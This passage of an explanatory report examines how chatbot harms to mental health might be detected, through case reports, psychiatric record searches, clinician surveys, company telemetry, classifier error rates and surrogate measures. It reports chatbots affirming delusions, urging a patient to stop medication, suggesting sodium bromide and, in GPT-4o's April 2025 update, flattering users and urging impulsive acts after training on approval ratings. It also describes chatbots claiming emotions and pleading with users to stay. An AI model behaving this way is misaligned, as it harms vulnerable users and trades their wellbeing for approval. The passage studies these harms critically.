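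Other effects of DES were much harder to notice. Clapp lists breast cancer, infertility, premature birth and early menopause among the problems more common in exposed daughters. Many unexposed women also have these problems, so researchers had to follow thousands of people for decades to find the difference.

Depression would be at least as hard to detect. If 200 of a family doctor's 2,000 patients are depressed in a given year, two more cases caused by chatbots would be indistinguishable from normal variation. A network of 1,000 such practices would have 200,000 cases plus 2,000 extra, and chance would typically move that total by only about 450. The rise would be visible, but a recession or a new way of diagnosing depression could also cause a 1% rise.

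Chatbots also differ from DES in how many people use them. If half of all adults use chatbots, as in Pew's survey of Americans, there is about a 3.5% chance that at least seven people in any group of eight patients are users. Among American teenagers, nearly two-thirds of whom have tried a chatbot, the chance is nearly 20%. Doctors would therefore learn little by asking only whether a patient uses one. It would be more useful to ask about less common behavior, such as talking to a chatbot for several hours a day.

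### From a hypothesis to case reports

Chatbot-associated psychosis is easier to notice than depression because the chatbot often features in the delusion. In 2023, before doctors had published any cases, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversations seem real and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia, according to *The Parallel Consultation*.

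Chatbot users and especially their relatives then began writing to Østergaard about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He called for several kinds of research, starting with case reports, in which clinicians describe individual patients in detail.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarizes many of the early reports. In one of the first, from 2025, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. Her symptoms began after she spent about two nights awake talking to GPT-4o. She had a history of depression and anxiety and was taking a stimulant, and either the drug or the lack of sleep could have contributed to psychosis.

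Her symptoms came back later, when she had stopped her medication and was still using the chatbot. In drug safety, a reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again is some of the best evidence a single case can offer. Her relapse is much weaker evidence against the chatbot, because stopping the medication alone could have caused it.

A 2026 report gives a better reason to ask about chatbots. A 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis didn't seem to respond to antipsychotic tablets. He was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with his fears about medication and encouraged him not to take it. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with other people. Doctors who didn't know about the chatbot could easily have concluded that the drug didn't work.

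In the case most like the DES story, a 60-year-old man developed paranoia and hallucinations after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, based on information from a chatbot. Bromide poisoning is very rare today and a blood test can confirm it, so a single case is fairly convincing.

The 35 reported instances that Abesadze and colleagues count are publications, not patients, and they include opinion articles, a review of news stories and a survey of 1,004 students. Doctors have described far fewer than 35 patients in detail.

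Most of these patients became ill quickly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians are seeing users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A doctor can connect two sleepless nights with a chatbot to the hospital admission that follows. It would be much harder to connect ordinary evening conversations to a belief that hardened over three years of them. So case reports are good evidence that a fast form of this harm is worth investigating, but they provide very little evidence about whether a slow form exists.

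### Two searches of patients' records

Case reports can't show how common a harm is because they don't include the total number of patients. To get that total, two groups of researchers searched the records of whole psychiatric services. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of them. They found 181 notes about 126 patients and, after reading them, judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of those patients.

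Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The other 16 cases fell into seven categories, including mania, depression and anxiety, with fewer than five in each. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

The second search was at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of patients receiving mental health care for AI-related words, and found 73 patients who also had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The notes of 28 described chatbot use that had made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

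The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. This suggests that people can develop delusions about AI without using a chatbot, just as people once developed delusions about radio and television.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| What counted as a case | Any potential harm to mental health | Worsened psychosis |
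| Cases | 38, including 11 with delusions | 28 |
| Delusions or psychosis per 10,000 patients | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The two rates in the last row are similar, but both depend on what clinicians happened to write down. Only 1 in about 430 of the Danish patients had a note mentioning a chatbot. Half of the patients were 27 or younger, so many more must have used one. If one in five did, the notes mention only about 1% of the users. The search also left out the names of other chatbots. We also can't say that chatbots harm 38 of every 126 patients who use them, because clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble.

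Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes increased over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. He also thinks that the 38 cases are only a small fraction of the total. Both may well be true, and both make the trend hard to interpret.

Ascertainment bias is the distortion that arises when people look harder for cases in some groups or periods than in others. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients every year, and chatbots worsen the symptoms of 100 of them. If staff ask 50 typical patients about chatbots in the first year, they will find about five cases. If they ask 400 three years later, they will find about 40, eight times as many, even though the number of patients harmed each year hasn't changed.

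### How far the Vanderbilt figures go

Bergson and colleagues report that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They note that this timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but that their study cannot show causation.

The period after the release makes up about 57% of the study, so if cases had arrived at a steady pace, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in it. In fact 24 did, and at a steady pace the chance of 24 or more is roughly 1 in 800. Cases were about 4.5 times as frequent after the release as before it, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 13 because only four cases came before. Something changed, but it wasn't necessarily the model. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, and similar growth in use among Vanderbilt's patients could explain the whole difference.

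Clinicians were also becoming more alert. In January 2026, almost three months before the study period ended, a Vanderbilt psychologist told The New York Times about seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, 2026). If all seven are among the 28 cases, one attentive clinician accounted for a quarter of them.

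The link to GPT-4o itself is even weaker, because the notes mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so patients in the last eight months of the study may have been using a different model. A better test would record the model used in each case and check whether cases per user fell after GPT-4o was replaced.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of patients who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots.

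That is plausible, but clinicians' habits could produce the same pattern. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, staff take a full history and look for anything that has recently changed. They are less likely to do so for a patient who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and relapsed before. Recipes probably come up in relaxed conversations with patients whom staff have known for a long time, which would lower the share of first episodes in the neutral group. The missing comparison is with patients who had psychosis but no mention of AI in their notes.

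A person in a first episode of psychosis may also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had one. Bergson and colleagues classed only three of the 28 as previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had brought on new symptoms.

The third result is the overall rate, 0.013% of patients. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's figure is more than five times as large and measures something different. The Vanderbilt rate is the share of people receiving mental health care over more than three years who had both a diagnosis and a note that a chatbot had made things worse. OpenAI's estimate covers a single week and includes users whose symptoms may have nothing to do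 with the chatbot.

The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot. If 5% of Vanderbilt's patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of those patients, or 20 times the published rate. Rates can also easily match by coincidence. The 38 Danish cases are 0.07% of the Danish patients, the same as OpenAI's figure, but they include people with eating disorders and anxiety.

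The Vanderbilt study gives good reason to investigate further, and its 28 cases are probably an undercount. But it provides little evidence of how common the harm is, whether it is growing, or which model is responsible.

### Asking the clinicians directly

A survey can collect observations that clinicians never recorded in a patient's notes. The New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, most of whom described negative experiences. Their accounts don't show how many clinicians had seen no problems. One of them, a forensic psychiatrist in California, said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated over violent felony charges in the previous year. A count out of a known total is closer to what a sentinel network would collect, although people facing such charges are not typical patients.

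*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. The 49% is the increase they saw over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. In the same survey, 76% said AI was negatively affecting their clients' wellbeing. That is a share of practitioners, so someone with one affected client counts as much as someone with 20. With 197 people, sampling error is only about six percentage points either way. The bigger risk is that practitioners worried about AI were more likely to take part.

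A random sample doesn't solve this problem if few people answer. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a survey that invited more than 22,000 randomly chosen psychologists and got 1,242 responses, which it reports as a completion rate of 6.3%. In the survey, 36% of psychologists said that patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. If nobody who ignored the invitation had seen distorted thinking or delusions, the true figure for these symptoms would be below 1%. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule it out. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% also said that patients felt supported or validated.

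The wording of a question can also change what a survey measures. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated any cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. One-third of the 93 people who answered said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes these as encounters with someone using AI "for mental-health purposes", including encounters through a close colleague. A patient who asks a chatbot for breathing exercises would fit that description even if the chatbot had not influenced their beliefs or symptoms. A sentinel network avoids this problem by agreeing on one case definition before it starts counting cases.

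None of these surveys followed the same clinicians over time or recorded how many patients each had seen. They are most useful for deciding what to include in the case definition. Dependence, for example, came up more than twice as often as delusions in the American survey, yet has received far less attention in case reports.

### What a real network would add

The most useful change would be to ask every patient about AI use, even when no one suspects a problem. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, say routine psychiatric assessment does not yet include a standard set of questions about AI use. They propose asking how and why a patient uses AI, how attached the patient is to it, whether it affects the patient's beliefs or safety, and how it affects daily life.

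Hudon and colleagues designed these questions for teaching and for interviews in which AI seems relevant, and they don't want clinicians to use them in equal depth with everyone. That is sensible for treatment, but a network that asked only the patients who seemed to have a problem would have the same ascertainment bias as the record searches. For surveillance, it would be better to ask every patient two or three short questions and give the longer interview to those whose answers are worrying.

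Each clinic would then report how many patients it had asked as well as how many cases it found. The clinic with 100 affected patients in the example would report 5 cases out of 50 and later 40 out of 400, and the false increase would disappear. Routine answers would also show how many patients use chatbots without any trouble. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that there are almost no estimates of how many patients use them for mental health. Morrin, in *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, plans to search another large set of psychiatric records, partly to learn how often they mention chatbots, but a search can only find what staff thought to record.

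Busy clinicians would probably need to be paid to ask patients about chatbots. *Valproate prescription to women of childbearing age in English primary care* used the English network's records to study prescriptions of valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. It reports that the network's records of long-term conditions, including bipolar disorder, have been more complete since the health service began paying practices to manage them.

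A network could also compare patients with similar people who are well, as the Boston doctors did. Suppose 20% of patients with a first episode of psychosis had been using a chatbot for more than two hours a day, compared with 10% of people of the same age from the same practices. With 50 people in each group, the odds ratio is 2.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 4.0. A large network could find 200 such patients much sooner than a single hospital, which might take years.

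The interviewer would have to ask about the months before the first symptoms. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly and withdraw from friends, and both could lead them to spend more time with a chatbot. In that case, heavy use would be an early symptom rather than a cause. Asking everyone once a year would help more, because the answers would be on file before anyone fell ill.

The main reason to start monitoring for slow harms now is to have records from before the harms appear. *Influenza and Respiratory Virus Surveillance, Vaccine Uptake, and Effectiveness* reports that the English network was already monitoring 38 infectious diseases when COVID-19 appeared, and added it at the start of 2020. A network that began recording chatbot use in 2027 might find nothing unusual for several years, but by 2032 it would have five years of exposure histories and a background rate for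 each problem it tracked. Without those histories, researchers would have to ask people to remember how they used a chatbot five years earlier.

Clinicians will still miss some of the harms on the list. Few people see a doctor because they have come to rely on a chatbot for every decision, or because their writing has got worse. A panel of schools that set the same unaided writing task each year would be more likely than psychiatrists to detect the loss of a skill. No professional may notice when adults gradually lose touch with their friends, although the chatbot's maker has records of how long they spend with it.

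## What can a company's own usage data show?

Telemetry is the record a company's systems keep of how people use its product. For a chatbot, it can include when each person sent a message, which model replied, whether the person rated the reply, and the conversation itself until the company deletes it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They use it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures measure exposure, not harm, and an average can hide the heaviest users. If 98 out of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other two used it for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

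OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those users might have paused or stopped by then without the reminder. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random share of users.

### From conversations to counts

To look for signs of harm, a company has to examine what people write. Staff can't read it all, so companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI writes detailed guides to what each category covers. Its guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

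OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known estimates of this kind, published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
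| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The percentages therefore represent at least 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people are in more than one group.

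Some users would have symptoms of mental illness even without ChatGPT, so these counts don't measure how many people it harmed. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT has a background rate of zero, because nobody can be attached to it without using it, but it is uncertain how often such attachment does any damage.

We also can't tell from the weekly figures how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. A slow harm might look more like the first case, with a group of long-term users gradually getting worse, but OpenAI didn't break the figures down by how long people had used ChatGPT.

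OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable, because its definitions, methods and users' behavior will change. It gave no new prevalence estimates in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) or *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The October 2026 figures on teenagers measure time spent rather than symptoms. This leaves a single set of estimates, which can't show whether anything is getting worse.

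### What small errors do to a rare event

When a problem is rare, most flags can be false even if the classifier is accurate, as with the dependence questionnaire in the earlier example. OpenAI acknowledges this but didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers.

Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users, 700 show signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 999 people. Only about 39% of the 1,629 flags are correct. The classifier flags 0.16% of users, more than double the true share.

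Among 1.2 billion weekly users, the same classifier would produce almost two million flags a week, about 1.2 million of them false. Human reviewers can check only a small share of the flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

If the company knows how often its classifier makes mistakes, it can correct the total without checking every flag:

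true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 0.1% here. The formula gives a true share of (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.07%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flagged share, a specificity of 99.95% would give a true share of about 0.13%, while 99.85% would give about 0.014%, roughly a ninth as much.

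A more practical approach is for reviewers to read a random sample of the flags. If 39% are right, the classifier has correctly flagged about 0.063% of users. The company still has to estimate how many it missed, which is much harder. In the example, the 70 missed users are spread among more than 998,000 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 of them to find one.

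Outsiders can get around this by planting cases they know the system should detect. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. None of the conversations triggered an alert to the parent. If 12 of those tests were fair and independent, we could be fairly confident that the system sends an alert in fewer than about 22% of such cases.

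OpenAI disputes that the tests were fair. According to Geo News, it said that accounts can take hours to link and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The tests also covered the whole process of alerting a parent, so an alert could have failed after the classifier had flagged a conversation. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists the rate of missed alerts among the facts OpenAI has not disclosed.

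Trends are even easier to get wrong than totals. If the true share in the example rose by 10%, the flagged share would rise by only 4%, because most flags are false and the number of false flags would stay the same. If a classifier update raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged share would jump by 61% with no change in users' health. The company could prevent this confusion by running both versions on the same conversations for a while.

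### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published much more about its method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Losing a skill counts only if it has one of these effects, so the study would miss much of the skill loss that researchers suspect.

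A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to cause each kind of distortion. For ratings of moderate or severe, it also looked for evidence that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. Finally, models summarized groups of similar conversations so that researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats.

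Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This category includes making up information as well as confirming a delusion. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The model detected actual false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actual actions against the user's values in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample.

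Sharma and colleagues say the figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. But false positives could make the figures too high. If 2% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and the classifier wrongly found a false belief in one in 40 of them, that error by itself would produce a rate of 0.05%. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, not mistakes by the classifier.

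The researchers compared the model's ratings with people's, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation moderate and the model rated it severe, the two ratings would count as agreeing, but such errors could easily inflate a rate as low as 0.076%.

The study gives stronger evidence about which conversations to examine. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If more programmers started using Claude, its overall rate would therefore fall, even though Claude would be no safer for someone asking about their marriage.

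Sharma and colleagues needed older conversations to look for a trend, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. They therefore used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025 and sharply around June.

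Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, at about that time, but the increase took several months, so the release probably doesn't explain all of it. Users also talked more about personal topics, but the rates rose within those topics as well.

Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have been giving ratings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and another 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number of risky conversations hasn't changed.

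Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may become more comfortable seeking advice or being vulnerable as they use Claude for longer. This is the explanation closest to a slow harm. If it is right, the same person's conversations should change over time, but the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not test this.

Limited storage time makes slow harms much harder to detect. A company that discovers a problem in 2030 cannot search conversations from 2026 if it has deleted them. It could instead keep monthly totals for each account, such as hours of use and the number of conversations in each risk category. These totals would take up little space and reveal much less than the conversations themselves, but the company would have to decide what to count before it knew what the harm was.

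### When users like what may be bad for them

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true of all three kinds of distortion. Ratings were also higher than usual when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, which makes sense because someone who has just become convinced of a conspiracy is likely to think the conversation went well. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, probably because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for.

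The comparison is a good reason not to treat user approval as evidence of safety. It doesn't prove that people prefer the riskier behavior, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off" before the launch, but the company went ahead because of positive results from A/B tests. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI's tests measured how long people used ChatGPT and how they rated its replies, according to Interconnects.

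OpenAI attributed the problem to training the model too heavily on those same ratings. The model had learned to win approval, which the company then measured as part of its testing, so a more agreeable model would do well whether or not it was good for people. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

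The flattery was obvious within a few replies, so users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. If an update instead made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT every month, few of them would complain. They might use it for longer and rate it more highly, which would improve the company's main measures as the harm grew.

### What telemetry leaves out

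The biggest gap in usage data is what happens to the person, who may lose a job or stop seeing friends without ever mentioning it in a chat. Hospital notes like those at Vanderbilt have the opposite problem, since they describe a patient's illness but contain little about the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues explain in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people in very different mental states can write very similar messages, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

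*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that current monitoring focuses on acute harms such as suicide and would not flag dependence or distorted beliefs that build up over months. Each conversation may look harmless on its own. OpenAI has begun to connect separate conversations through "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs, but it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them for suicide, self-harm and threats to others. The summaries might help ChatGPT recognize a crisis that develops over several conversations, but they were not built to detect dependence that grows over three years.

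Comparing new users with people who have used the product for years can give a misleading picture of slower changes, because the people who stay are different from the people who leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and it gradually makes 100 of them distressed. If 80 of those 100 quit, along with 400 of the others, only 20 of the remaining 520 users are distressed. The harm affected 10% of the people who started but less than 4% of those who are left.

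Dependence could produce the opposite error. If 100 of the 1,000 users were dependent from the beginning and all of them stayed, while 500 of the others left, the dependent share would double from 10% to 20% with no new cases. A company can avoid both errors by following everyone in a group of new users, but it would need to survey those who leave, because telemetry stops when they stop using the product.

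Some users who leave will have switched to a rival product. If someone moves their late-night conversations from ChatGPT to a companion app, OpenAI's records will show a heavy user cutting down and the app's will show a new user who is already attached, but neither company can see the whole history. Even within one product, a person may use several accounts or none. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it identifies teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

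### Monitoring the chatbot instead of the user

Telemetry contains little about people's lives, so Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) suggest using it to measure the chatbot's behavior. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* describes their detectors for eight chatbot behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. Four are claims to be like a person, such as claiming to have emotions or a body. The others include asking users to stay because the chatbot needs them, presenting itself as better than human company, and promising always to agree.

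In their best system, a simple classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model then checks them, which costs much less than having the language model read everything. In tests on replies labeled by a person, an average of 86% of the replies the system flagged for each of the eight behaviors did show that behavior, and the system caught an average of 76% of the replies that showed it. The test set contained far more of these behaviors than ordinary conversations do, so a larger share of the system's flags would probably be wrong in everyday use.

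On a sample of ordinary conversations, the two-step system flagged 1.5% of replies. The language model alone flagged 0.4%, which is odd because the two-step system is supposed to flag a reply only when the language model agrees. Akpinar and colleagues did not label the unflagged replies in that sample, so they couldn't estimate how many the system had missed.

They also applied it to 705 conversations from people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. It flagged 14.9% of the replies, and the flags came in clusters. For instance, when the chatbot encouraged attachment in one reply, its next reply was about seven times as likely as an average one to do the same.

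This clustering could occur even if the chatbot's behavior never changed during a conversation. Suppose the chatbot claims to have emotions in 30% of its replies in half of all conversations, and never does so in the other half. The average is 15%, but after one such claim, the chance of another in the next reply is 30%. To detect escalation, researchers would need to compare early and late replies in the same conversation.

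Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude had the potential to distort someone's view of reality, the problem usually escalated over the conversation, as the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. When people relied on Claude for moral judgments or personal decisions, the pattern was more often stable. A detector based on escalation might therefore work better for delusions than for dependence.

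Morrin and colleagues recommend measuring when the first warning sign appears in a conversation and what happens after it. They point out that many laboratory tests stop after about five exchanges, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds over days or weeks.

Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm. Their detectors could still help researchers study slow harms because they record exposure. If a company counted how often its chatbot encouraged each user's attachment, researchers could check years later whether the users with the highest counts had become lonelier. But Akpinar and colleagues advise companies to keep such results only as long as monitoring requires, which could be many years for a slow harm.

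### Connecting chat logs to people's health

Some users are willing to give researchers their conversations, as 19 people did for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that the chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. According to Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, most of the people who had developed delusions had formed a strong relationship with their chatbot and believed it was sentient.

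Logs like these record what a chatbot said, which people may not remember accurately after a psychotic episode. But the participants all believed that chatbots had harmed them. Without logs from similar people who weren't harmed, researchers can't tell which features of the conversations matter.

Logs can also show the order of events, which could help determine whether heavy use contributed to psychosis or was an early symptom of it. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a study that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, are planning with Stanford University. They will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, partly to look for signs in the logs that could predict a crisis.

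The San Francisco psychiatrists had already used chat logs in the case of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. It had told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. An interview would probably not have recovered both statements. With timestamps, researchers could also check when she started staying up all night and whether her first strange beliefs came before or after that.

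Morrin and colleagues want to do this on a larger scale. They propose that clinicians report suspected cases, ask patients to donate their conversations, and link these to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They stress that patients would have to consent and researchers would need strict privacy controls.

Latency would be a problem even for a very large project of this kind. If a million users took part, with the same risk, latency and background rate as in the earlier example of ten million users, about 33 cases would have appeared after two years, too few to stand out among roughly 2,000 unrelated ones.

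Researchers could use the logs to detect those cases if the harm fell mainly on heavy users. Suppose all 33 were among the 50,000 people who used the chatbot most. That group would normally have about 100 cases in two years, give or take 10, but would instead have 133. Researchers would still need to check whether the heaviest users were already more likely to become ill, but they would have a signal years before half of the harm had appeared.

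## Can weeks of measurement stand in for years of use?

Even a large project that links chat logs to health records has to wait for some participants to fall ill. A surrogate measure, a short-term measurement used to predict a long-term outcome, could cut that wait to weeks. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumor size to predict how long patients will live. For chatbots, loneliness after two weeks might predict depression after five years, and a company's usage data could supply other possible measures, such as hours of late-night use.

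A measurement can predict an outcome and still be useless as a surrogate. Gray hair predicts death fairly well, but dyeing it doesn't save anyone. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, therefore proposed a strict condition, which is that the surrogate must carry the whole effect of the exposure on the outcome. If W is whether someone used the chatbot, S is their loneliness after two weeks and Y is depression after five years, the condition is:

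P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

A loneliness score can stand in for later depression only if chatbot users and non-users with the same score are equally likely to be depressed five years later. If users are more likely to be depressed, the chatbot may be doing harm by a route the score doesn't capture, such as ruining their sleep.

The condition can fail even if the chatbot affects mental health only through loneliness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this happens when something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose people with close friends are less lonely now and less depressed later, mostly because of the friends. Older data would link low loneliness to good mental health, so a chatbot that lowered loneliness scores without giving people friends would look more protective than it is.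 In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse.

Even when the condition is met, a short-term change doesn't prove long-term harm, according to *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* For example, if loneliness raised the risk of depression only at scores above 60 out of 80, a chatbot that moved people from 30 to 35 would increase loneliness, the surrogate, without affecting depression.

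### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide looked like good treatments because they suppressed the beats well.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning in the late 1980s. Its researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

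The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack doesn't improve survival and can increase deaths. The drugs had suppressed arrhythmias, the surrogate measure, in every patient who entered the trial, so they must have affected survival by some other route, which the researchers could not identify at the time.

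More short-term measurements might not have helped, because fainting, chest pain and several kinds of non-fatal arrhythmia were about equally common in both groups. Individual doctors could easily have missed the extra deaths, since a cardiologist with 20 such patients would have expected about 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them.

Short-term results for AI companions could mislead us in a similar way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up from one conversation to the next. A company could truthfully say that its companion makes people less lonely after every conversation without knowing how lonely they will be after three years.

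### Combining several surrogates

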